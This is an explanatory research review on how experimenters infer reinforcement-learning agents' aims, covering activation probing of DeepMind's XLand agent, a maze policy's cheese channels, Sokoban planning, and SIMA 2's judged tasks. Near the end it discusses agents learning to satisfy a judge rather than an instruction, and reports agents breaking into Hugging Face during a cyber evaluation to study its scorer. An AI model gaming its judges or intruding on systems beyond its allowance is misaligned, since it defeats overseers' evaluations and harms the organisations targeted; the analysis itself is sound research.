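Experiments with false or missing goals infer an agent's aim from its behaviour, and some would need newly trained agents. Researchers can also probe an existing agent, testing whether they can read a given fact from its activations, the numbers its network computes between observation and action. Two agents that behave alike may still compute different things, so activations could in principle provide evidence for one account of an agent's aims over another when held-out scores can't. Most of what Stooke and colleagues found by probing their XLand agent concerns how it keeps track of the goal it was given.

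### A map of the agent's activations

The XLand researchers ran the trained agent for 30,000 episodes on tasks drawn at random from the test set. They recorded the output of three parts of its network: the recurrent memory, the goal embedding, and GOAT, which uses the goal to select information from the memory. They then fitted a separate Kohonen network to each part's output.

A Kohonen network, also known as a self-organizing map, sums up a very large number of data points with a much smaller number of reference points. A data point here is the list of activations that one part of the agent's network produced at one moment. The paper calls the reference points "Kohonen neurons", but they aren't neurons in the agent. Each has an adjustable position among the data points and a fixed place on a flat, round grid. Fitting repeats three steps many times:

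1. Take a data point x and find the nearest reference point, ι(x) = argminⱼ ‖x − hⱼ‖, where hⱼ is the position of reference point j.
2. Move that reference point a little towards x.
3. Move its neighbours on the grid towards x as well, by less the further away they are.

Neighbouring places on the grid come to represent similar activations, so the grid is a rough map of the states the network gets into. The fitting uses no information about what was happening in the game, whereas an ordinary linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one particular fact.

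The labels come in afterwards. For a yes-or-no property p, such as "the agent is holding an object", the researchers calculate its share at each reference point i:

c_pi = (states nearest to i that have property p) / (all states nearest to i)

They then guess that a state has the property if the share at its reference point reaches some threshold T. To score the guesses they use balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates, one for states that have the property and one for states that don't:

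BAC = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" guesses, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. The reported figure uses the threshold that gives the best result, and a property counts as present in a part of the network if the figure is at least 0.8.

Suppose a map has only four reference points, and 100 of 1,000 recorded states are rewarding.

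| Reference point | States nearest to it | Rewarding states among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| C | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| D | 500 | 5 | 1% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, only states at A get the label "rewarding". That is right for 70 of the 100 rewarding states and 870 of the 900 others, so the balanced accuracy is ½ (0.70 + 0.97) ≈ 0.83. A threshold of 10 percent adds the states at B and does slightly better:

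½ (85/100 + 785/900) ≈ 0.86

The property therefore counts as present. Plain accuracy would mislead here, because always guessing "not rewarding" would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 states, more than the map's 870, but would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

A property that doesn't reach the 0.8 threshold may still be present in the activations. The map arranges states by overall similarity, so a property that changes the activations only slightly can fail to show up. A probe trained to find that property might still detect it.

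### What the maps showed

The recurrent memory's map separates early moments from late ones, and moments when the agent is holding an object from moments when it isn't. The goal embedding's map shows neither distinction, as expected of a module that processes only the goal. Both distinctions reappear in GOAT's output, so the information reaches the part of the network that picks actions.

Stooke and colleagues found that the agent represents whether it is in a rewarding state, although it never observes its reward. They also tested a stricter property, "rewarding state and knows it", which requires the state to be rewarding and the network's predicate predictor to be right about every predicate in the option that earns the reward. The maps clearly show both properties.

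They then tested whether the agent represents the state of all the relations in its goal, including those that matter only to options it isn't pursuing. None of the three parts did. They conclude that the agent has a very good but focused understanding of the world and attends mainly to what its current option requires. That is plausible, but the test treats all the relations as one property, so it could fail because the agent had lost track of a single predicate in one option. It therefore doesn't show that the agent tracks none of the other options. In the episode with the black pyramid, the agent's value estimate for an option it wasn't pursuing jumped as soon as the yellow sphere came into view, so it must have been tracking that option to some extent.

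The goal embedding's map has a small region for states in which several predicates still have to change before the agent earns reward, and a large region around it for states in which one change is enough. The goal embedding doesn't receive the image, so it has no information about what has changed in the world. The regions probably reflect the length of the goal, because if every option has a single predicate, the agent can never be more than one change from a reward. A probe can thus score well on a fact about the world by detecting a correlated fact about the goal.

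The number of options in a goal can be read from the goal embedding but not from GOAT's output. Stooke and colleagues infer that any decision that depends on this number can happen before that stage. The part of the network that picks actions seems to use the option the agent is pursuing rather than the goal as written. This is evidence about how the agent follows a goal, but an agent could work this way whatever its reason for following it.

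A single reference point was enough to reach a balanced accuracy above 0.75 for each of four properties: being early in the episode, expecting a lot of future reward, being in a rewarding state, and lacking several predicates. That is a strong result for one point on a map fitted without labels, although it is below the 0.8 required of a whole map.

### What consistent values show

The last measurement concerns the agent's value estimates, which should be at least as high for a whole goal as for its best option. Stooke and colleagues measured how often the trained agent's estimates respect this:

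Pr[v̂⁽⁰⁾ ≥ maxᵢ v̂⁽ⁱ⁾]

Here v̂⁽⁰⁾ is the estimate for the whole goal and v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the estimate for option i. The researchers calculated the share of time steps in each episode on which the condition held, using goals with two or three options, since it holds trivially for goals with one. That share averaged around 90 percent.

The measure counts how often the estimates fail, but not by how much. If the agent values A at 0.62 and "A or B" at 0.60, the step counts as a failure, just as it would if "A or B" were valued at 0.10. So the remaining 10 percent could be mostly small errors.

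The 90 percent figure shows that the agent's predictions are fairly consistent with the logic of its goals. It isn't evidence of what the agent has learned to pursue, because training fits the predictions to the reward for the supplied goal. An agent that had learned to seek out purple spheres wouldn't be expected to predict more reward when it held one, unless the supplied goal required that. Experiments in CoinRun had already shown that an agent's actions don't always match its predictions.

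### How much of this was built in

The designers had built the predicate predictor, the option values and the pressure towards consistency into the network and its training. Reward in XLand is a simple function of the predicates, so a network that has learned to predict them needs to learn little more to recognize a rewarding state. The probing results show that this training worked. Finding the same representations in an agent that had learned from reward alone would be more surprising.

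Reading a fact off the activations also doesn't show that the agent uses it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) treats a trained probe as evidence that a property is present, and reserves causal claims for tests of whether the network uses it. A causal test changes the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The XLand analysis that produced the maps did not include such a test.

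In one XLand episode, the agent stopped moving the cubes in the three-cube puzzle. According to Stooke and colleagues, its activations and value estimates at that point still didn't look like those of a "content" agent. They use that word for a pattern they had seen at the end of other successful episodes. Either the agent stopped for some reason other than recognizing a rewarding state, or it recognized one using a signal that this pattern doesn't capture.

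### "Rewarding" or "goal satisfied"?

In every state used to make the maps, "this state is rewarding" and "this state satisfies the goal input" are either both true or both false, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The second description is safer, because if the agent were given a false goal, its activations could only track that goal. An agent that seeks reward might use the same representation as its best estimate of whether it was being rewarded, so finding the representation isn't evidence against the view that the agent seeks reward.

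Even "goal satisfied" may be too strong a description. In ordinary episodes, rewarding states probably share other features. For example, they tend to come later, and an agent that has met its goal has less reason to keep moving objects. A map could separate many rewarding states from the rest by these features without representing whether the scene matches the goal.

To test this, a researcher could keep the scene fixed, swap in a goal that the scene doesn't satisfy, and check whether the probe's output changes. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports such a test on the robot policy π0.5. The policy's internal features shifted when the instruction changed, but a probe for success scored the original goal higher in only 53.7 percent of pairs, barely above chance. In two further runs, one with a different random seed and one at a deeper layer, the swapped-in goal scored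 slightly higher on average. A probe that predicts success may therefore be responding mostly to the scene's appearance. XLand agents depend on their goal input far more than many robots depend on their instructions, so they would probably do better on this test, but the published maps don't include it.

The properties that Stooke and colleagues report concern the episode, the supplied goal and the agent's progress towards it. Their maps do not include a search for an aim of the agent's own. An aim that stayed the same across supplied goals would show up only by giving the agent many different goals in the same scene and checking whether something in its activations favours the same outcome each time.

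### A maze network that had to learn what to seek

An agent with no goal input has to store in its parameters whatever it has learned to seek, so researchers have more reason to look for a goal there. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a cheese-finding agent from the team behind the CoinRun experiment. Its network has 3.5 million parameters, close to the outside estimate for XLand's network. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for that corner.

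In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes part, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances predicted whether it would with 82.4 percent accuracy. For a given path length, the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

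About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids called channels, each laid out like the maze. By looking at the channels, the researchers found 11 that track the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these 11, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

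The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. This often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, and it ignored the real cheese on the way. The method worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

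These edits change where the agent takes the cheese to be. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, which often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding that difference a second time didn't make the agent any keener to reach it. The channels are therefore closer to a belief about where the cheese is than to a desire for it. The desire, if that is the right word, lies in whatever makes the rest of the network steer towards the marked spot, which the study didn't isolate.

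### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Later work has found plans inside agents that receive no goal as input. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The task never changes, and the agent learns it from reward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next enter it or push a box off it. The decoded directions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

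The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the agent would plan the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent also solved the level.

| What the edit redirected | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

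The ranges cover the network's three layers. The agent used these plans. The edits changed its route but not its goal, so it could take a worse route and still get every box onto a target.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read a similar Sokoban network's plan directly from individual channels, without probes. These path channels mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move in a given direction. When the researchers erased what 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. The network builds its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It has a few channels that mostly mark where the targets are,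 and the researchers found similar structures in four other networks.

The Sokoban findings are much more detailed than anything known about XLand's agents, but they don't settle what the agent's terminal goal is. An agent whose terminal goal is to put boxes on targets would make the same plans as one whose terminal goal is reward, because nothing else in Sokoban earns reward.

### When the goal is readable but editing it does little

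Similar methods have had mixed results in systems that receive their goal as an input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid in text form and told it to move to a goal square. Their probe recognized 83 to 99 percent of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also marked neighbouring squares as the goal. The grids decoded by the probe explained some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one.

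Redirecting the model by changing its activations was much harder than reading information from them. The researchers copied in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer, at the positions the probes had used, didn't redirect the model. Its choice of moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, either at the grid text or just before the model's answer.

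*STAGE* (2026) describes a similar gap in the robot policy OpenVLA. A linear probe could read the target from its activations, but copying in activations from a run with a different target moved the robot's action towards that target in only 37 percent of 100 examples. The paper calls this a preliminary check and doesn't claim it proves that the policy ignores the information. The network may store the target in several places, as the maze network did with the cheese. If so, the other copies would still control the action after one was edited.

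Arghal and colleagues also found what looks like an aim of the model's own. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt didn't fully override this association. A search for constant aims in XLand agents should look for this kind of tendency. Here, too, the evidence comes only from behaviour, since the probes had categories for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, but none for keys.

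### Causal tests for an agent that is told its goal

To apply these methods to an XLand-type agent, researchers would have to decide which activations to edit. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways to edit a language model's attention heads, which match a query against stored information. Copying the query from another run changes what a head searches for, while copying the stored information changes what it finds. Mini and colleagues' edits to the cheese channels had the second effect on the maze agent.

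GOAT uses a query too, but copying in the query from a run with a different goal would probably just make the agent pursue that goal, as it does when experimenters change its goal input mid-episode. Editing the option values wouldn't help much either, because GOAT favours the highest-valued option by design, so the agent would tend to follow the edited values whatever its goal.

The signal for "goal satisfied" is a better candidate. Suppose an agent is resting because the sphere is near the pyramid, as its goal requires. Suppose researchers then isolate the part of GOAT's output that marks this success and add it at every step to a run where the agent's goal is to hold a black cube it hasn't found yet. If the agent stops searching, the network has a success signal that controls its behaviour across goals. That would count against the simplest form of conditioned behaviour, a collection of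 separate responses to separate goals. It would fit input satisfaction and reward seeking well, but an agent that adopts each goal in turn could also use the signal to check whether it had finished. If the agent keeps searching, the signal may be unused, or the network may have other copies of it.

Researchers could start looking for a constant aim in an agent's behaviour. Brown and Young averaged their maze agents' preference scores over all objects that shared a colour or a shape, to measure how much an agent values red things or crosses. Researchers could look for activations that predict such a score in an XLand agent under many different goals, and then remove them. Suppose the score is for purple objects. If the agent picks them up because that helps with its supplied goals, its returns should fall after the removal. If its returns stay the same or rise, and it now leaves purple objects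 alone, the preference wasn't helping with those goals. It could then be a separate aim or an old habit that had stopped being useful. To tell which, researchers would need to test how much reward the agent gives up to get purple objects.

Failing to find such an aim would be weak evidence that none exists. Even in the maze network, where the researchers knew what to look for, the 11 channels didn't account for all of the cheese-seeking.

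## Later task spaces: goals shown, hidden or given in language

XLand's agents see their goal but not their reward, so they can't notice if the two disagree. Later task spaces give the agent different information, which affects what a test could reveal about its aims. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a DeepMind agent that sees both its goal and its reward. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built an imitation of XLand that needs less computing power, and mostly showed their agents the reward but not the goal. In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) gave an agent its goals in ordinary language and tested it in video games and computer-generated worlds.

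Both of XLand's direct successors add production rules, under which certain objects disappear when they meet and other objects take their place.

| System | Goal observed? | Reward observed? | Rules observed? | What is new at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | Yes, as codes | No | It has no production rules | Games and worlds |
| XLand 2.0 | Yes, as codes | Yes | Fully, partly or not at all, depending on the task | Combinations of goal and rules, and worlds |
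| XLand-MiniGrid, main experiments | No | Yes | No | In one experiment, whole types of goal |
| XLand-MiniGrid, side experiment | Yes, as codes | Available | Yes | Tasks |
| SIMA 2 | Yes, in language | No | Only through play and on-screen text | Games and generated worlds |

### A visible goal with hidden rules

A production rule in XLand 2.0 has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects that appear when it is met. The task generator can hide a whole rule, hide one object wherever it appears in the rules, or hide the relation that triggers a rule. In one hand-written task, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

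The agent, called AdA (for "adaptive agent"), sees its goal throughout but has to discover how to reach it. It gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Its parameters stay fixed during the test, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from what it remembers.

Goals in XLand 2.0 are simpler than those in the original XLand. Each is a single relation or its negation, without "and" or "or". Four relations and twelve kinds of object allow only a few hundred goals, while the main training pool combined 500,000 games with 50,000 worlds. Bauer and colleagues kept all the test games out of training, but they count a goal together with its rules as one game. AdA had therefore almost certainly met every test goal in training, but the way to reach it was new.

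The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues scored it on 1,000 test tasks by dividing its reward in the last trial by the best reward a copy of AdA achieved after extra training on those tasks. More trials raised this score on over 80 percent of the tasks, with the largest gain between one trial and two. A version that also trained on two-player tasks adapted on almost 90 percent of its test tasks.

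The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, after each person had completed 23 practice tasks. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA's scores generally rose at least as steeply as theirs. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so this failure fits Shah's account of training variety.

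These results are evidence about how well AdA learns the rules of a new world. They don't favour one account of the agent's aims over another, because an agent would have reason to learn the rules whether it adopted its goal, wanted its input satisfied or sought reward.

AdA would be a better subject than XLand's original agent for a test with a false goal, because its input includes the reward from the previous time step. The experimenter therefore wouldn't need to add a lamp that signals reward.

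AdA observes only part of the world, so this reading can help it by confirming that a goal still holds out of view. But the reading never contradicted the goal in training, so AdA might not have learned how to respond to a contradiction.

AdA's memory also receives the goal, unlike the memory of XLand's agent, so AdA would suit a test in which the experimenter blanks the goal input after the first trial. If AdA kept pursuing the old goal, it could still be repeating what worked in that trial out of habit.

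Another possible test is to show AdA a demonstration of a different goal from the one in its input, then see whether it follows the demonstration or its input in later trials. Bauer and colleagues let a specially trained teacher control AdA's body in the first trial while AdA observed. AdA then did better in later trials than it did without the demonstration, but not as well as the teacher. They had never trained it with such demonstrations. The sphere-visiting agent described earlier followed a misleading expert, but it had no separate goal input to contradict that expert.

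### What hiding the goal changes

XLand isn't publicly available, and training AdA from scratch took about five weeks. XLand-MiniGrid is an open-source alternative that uses flat grids instead of three-dimensional worlds, so it runs much faster. It stores the goals and rules as codes, but Nikulin and colleagues withheld these codes from the agent in their main experiments. They describe this as a conscious choice and note that other researchers can easily give the agent the codes.

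In an example task, the agent has to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns the pair into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead makes the task unsolvable until the next trial. Nobody tells the agent any of this, so it has to work out which actions lead to reward, using the reward it receives and the memory it keeps across trials.

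Bayes' rule describes what an ideal learner would do here. Let h be everything the agent has experienced in the task so far, and let R(sₜ, g) be the reward that goal g would give in state sₜ. The probability of each possible goal is then

P(g | h) ∝ P(g) × Πₜ 1[rₜ = R(sₜ, g)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if goal g would have produced the reward rₜ that the agent received, and 0 otherwise. An unrewarded attempt therefore rules out every goal it would have satisfied. P(g) is the learner's initial probability for goal g, which for a trained agent depends on the goals it met in training.

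Suppose there are ten equally likely goals and each trial leaves time to test five of them. An agent that remembers its failures has a 50 percent chance of finding the right goal in the first trial and is certain to have found it by the end of the second. From the third trial on, it can pursue that goal immediately. An agent that forgets everything and tests five goals at random succeeds in half of its trials on average, however many it gets. A test with a hidden goal therefore measures how well the agent explores, remembers and draws conclusions from reward, but not whether it can follow a goal it is given.

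The agents that Nikulin and colleagues trained did this rather poorly. Each agent had 25 trials on each of 4,096 tasks, and its returns were far below the optimum, especially on the harder tasks. Even a trillion steps of training on the most varied set of tasks left much room for improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers removed some types of goal from training and then tested the agents on them. The agents did much worse than on the training tasks, even in the simplest set. This is a more demanding test than XLand's, whose held-out goals recombined familiar predicates. A likely explanation is that the agents had learned in training where to look for reward, and didn't look for types of condition that had never been rewarded.

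The returns alone don't show how the agents failed. An agent might wander without finding anything, or it might competently satisfy one condition after another that used to earn reward. The second pattern would resemble goal misgeneralization. A record of which conditions the agent satisfied could distinguish the two.

Showing the goal doesn't make every task easy either. In a preliminary experiment, Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent both the goal and the rules, trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks, but not optimally, and its 20th-percentile score was close to zero. This experiment used a different training setup from the main ones, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the goal input helped.

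### The agent's own aim when there is no goal input

An agent without a goal input can't adopt a supplied goal or try to satisfy the input, but we can still ask what it is aiming at. Suppose it discovers in the first trial that putting a red circle next to a green one brings reward, and goes straight to the circles in every later trial. It might want the reward itself. It might have used the reward to identify a goal, and now want the circles next to each other for the rest of the episode. Or it may have learned to repeat whatever preceded a reward, without preferring any outcome to another.

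All three accounts predict the same returns, and it is hard to tell them apart by giving the agent a false reward. A tile might deliver reward whenever the agent stands on it, although the hidden goal has nothing to do with the tile. The agent knows about the hidden goal only through reward, so as far as it can tell, standing on the tile is the goal. To recognize the reward as false, it would need some other information about what it is supposed to do.

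AdA does have such information, because it observes both its goal and its reward, although its published tests never set one against the other.

Researchers could still get some evidence of what a hidden-goal agent pursues by changing the rewarded condition between trials. An agent that had learned the goal of putting the circles together would keep doing so without reward, while a reward-seeking agent would eventually stop and search again. But a reward-seeking agent that had never experienced such a change in training might also persist because it was slow to notice. It would need training on tasks in which the rewarded condition changes, and that training could itself teach it to abandon old goals.

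### Instructions in ordinary language

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. It sees the same screen as a human player and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its prompt contains the current instruction, such as "Gather wood". Bolton and colleagues first trained it to imitate recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined a starting state, an instruction and a program that checked for success.

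Google DeepMind's separate announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), presents the agent as evolving from an instruction-follower into a gaming companion, but the paper's success rates measure whether the agent carries out instructions. In research environments and Minecraft, a program judges success by checking the environment's true state. In most commercial games, a program looks for text or colours on the screen, or checks the agent's key presses. Where no program can easily judge the task, five people rate a video of the attempt.

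| Where the agent was tested | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Environments used in training | Programs and human raters | About twice the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and close to experienced people |
| ASKA, a game kept out of training | Program checking the screen and actions | Over 10% above SIMA 1 |
| Minecraft, also kept out | Program checking the world's state | Over 10% above SIMA 1, with successes in 26 of 50 task categories |
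| Genie 3 worlds, before training there | No scoring, only described examples | Reached chosen landmarks in many worlds |
| Genie 3 worlds, after training there | A Gemini model | Higher scores on nearly all training tasks and most held-out ones |

People playing the two held-out games for the first time succeeded at about 32 percent of sampled tasks in ASKA and 19 percent in Minecraft. Bolton and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons with the agent, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

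Genie 3 is a model that generates an interactive world from a text description or an opening image. SIMA 2 had trained only in research environments and video games, so Genie 3's photorealistic worlds were new to it. The first tests in these worlds produced examples of successful navigation but no success rate.

For the scored tests, the researchers trained the agent further in urban Genie 3 worlds and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores on the training tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and it also outscored its earlier version on most tasks in the natural worlds.

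The same method worked in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the Gemini model whose scores had guided the training again scored the results.

In a second ASKA experiment, a Gemini model also chose the practice tasks. People then instructed the agent by hand, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This is a more independent check because the game determines whether the shelter gets built, rather than a model's assessment of a video.

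### How far language and pretraining loosen XLand's limit

Free language lets people give an agent many more goals. Shah predicted that XLand agents would fail on objectives that their training predicates couldn't express. SIMA 2 can go to a house "colored like a ripe tomato", and it can follow instructions in French or emojis although its game training used only English. Bolton and colleagues give these as examples, without success rates. The examples still show that an agent can understand an instruction even if it was never rewarded for following one like it.

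This understanding comes from pretraining, the earlier training on text and images. But pretraining didn't supply the ability to act. Ordinary Gemini models without game training succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of the program-judged tasks. Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as held out. It had already given Gemini a good deal of information about Minecraft, and the researchers chose ASKA partly because it was a recent game.

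Language also lets one instruction change the meaning of later ones. In one demonstration, a larger Gemini model directed SIMA 2, and a user told the combined system to do the opposite of everything it heard from then on. When the user said "Go right", it went left. A system that cared only about following the literal wording of the latest instruction would have gone right. But the first instruction is also part of the input, so the system may still have been satisfying its input as a whole. A reward seeker would also go left if it expected to be judged by the user's original request.

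Training on text can also teach a model that tests have judges and that judges make mistakes. The model could therefore distinguish between following the instruction and doing what the judge will accept.

In XLand the goal input specified the reward predicate exactly. Most sentences have no such formula, so SIMA 2's judges have to approximate whether the agent has done what the instruction says. A program that looks for on-screen text might pass an agent that brings up the text by accident. Bolton and colleagues tightened their tests partly to prevent this. Where applicable, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit what the agent may do after it succeeds.

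Training with language therefore probably includes some distinguishing cases that XLand lacked, but scores from the same judge can't show how an agent handles them. Suppose that in 5 of 100 tasks, the judge accepts only something other than what the instruction asks for, and that two agents each achieve what they attempt 80 percent of the time. The agent that follows instructions passes 76 tasks on average (0.8 × 95), while the one that aims for whatever the judge accepts passes 80. The second agent would score higher, and further training on the judge's scores would push agents toward its behavior.

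In its training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate both on tasks judged by programs and on tasks judged by people. The similar gain on tasks judged by people is some evidence that SIMA 2 hadn't mainly learned to trigger the programs' checks. There is less evidence of this kind for the improvement in Genie 3 worlds, because one Gemini model supplied both the training scores and the final ones. Human ratings of the same videos would show how much of that improvement came from doing the tasks better.

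For more capable agents, following the instruction and scoring well have already diverged. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

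The surroundings can also reveal the task. Someone who enters a candy store might well look for a lollipop without being told to, so an agent could pass that test while paying little attention to the instruction. Blank and contradictory instructions exposed this problem in robots, and they would work here too. For example, telling the agent to find the cash register in the same store would show whether it was following the instruction or just responding to the scene.

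Generated worlds should make such tests easier to build. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a newer world generator with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Greater realism alone only adds to the variety of worlds. To learn about an agent's aims, researchers would have to use such a generator to create situations in which the instruction, the scene and the judge's score each favour a different action.
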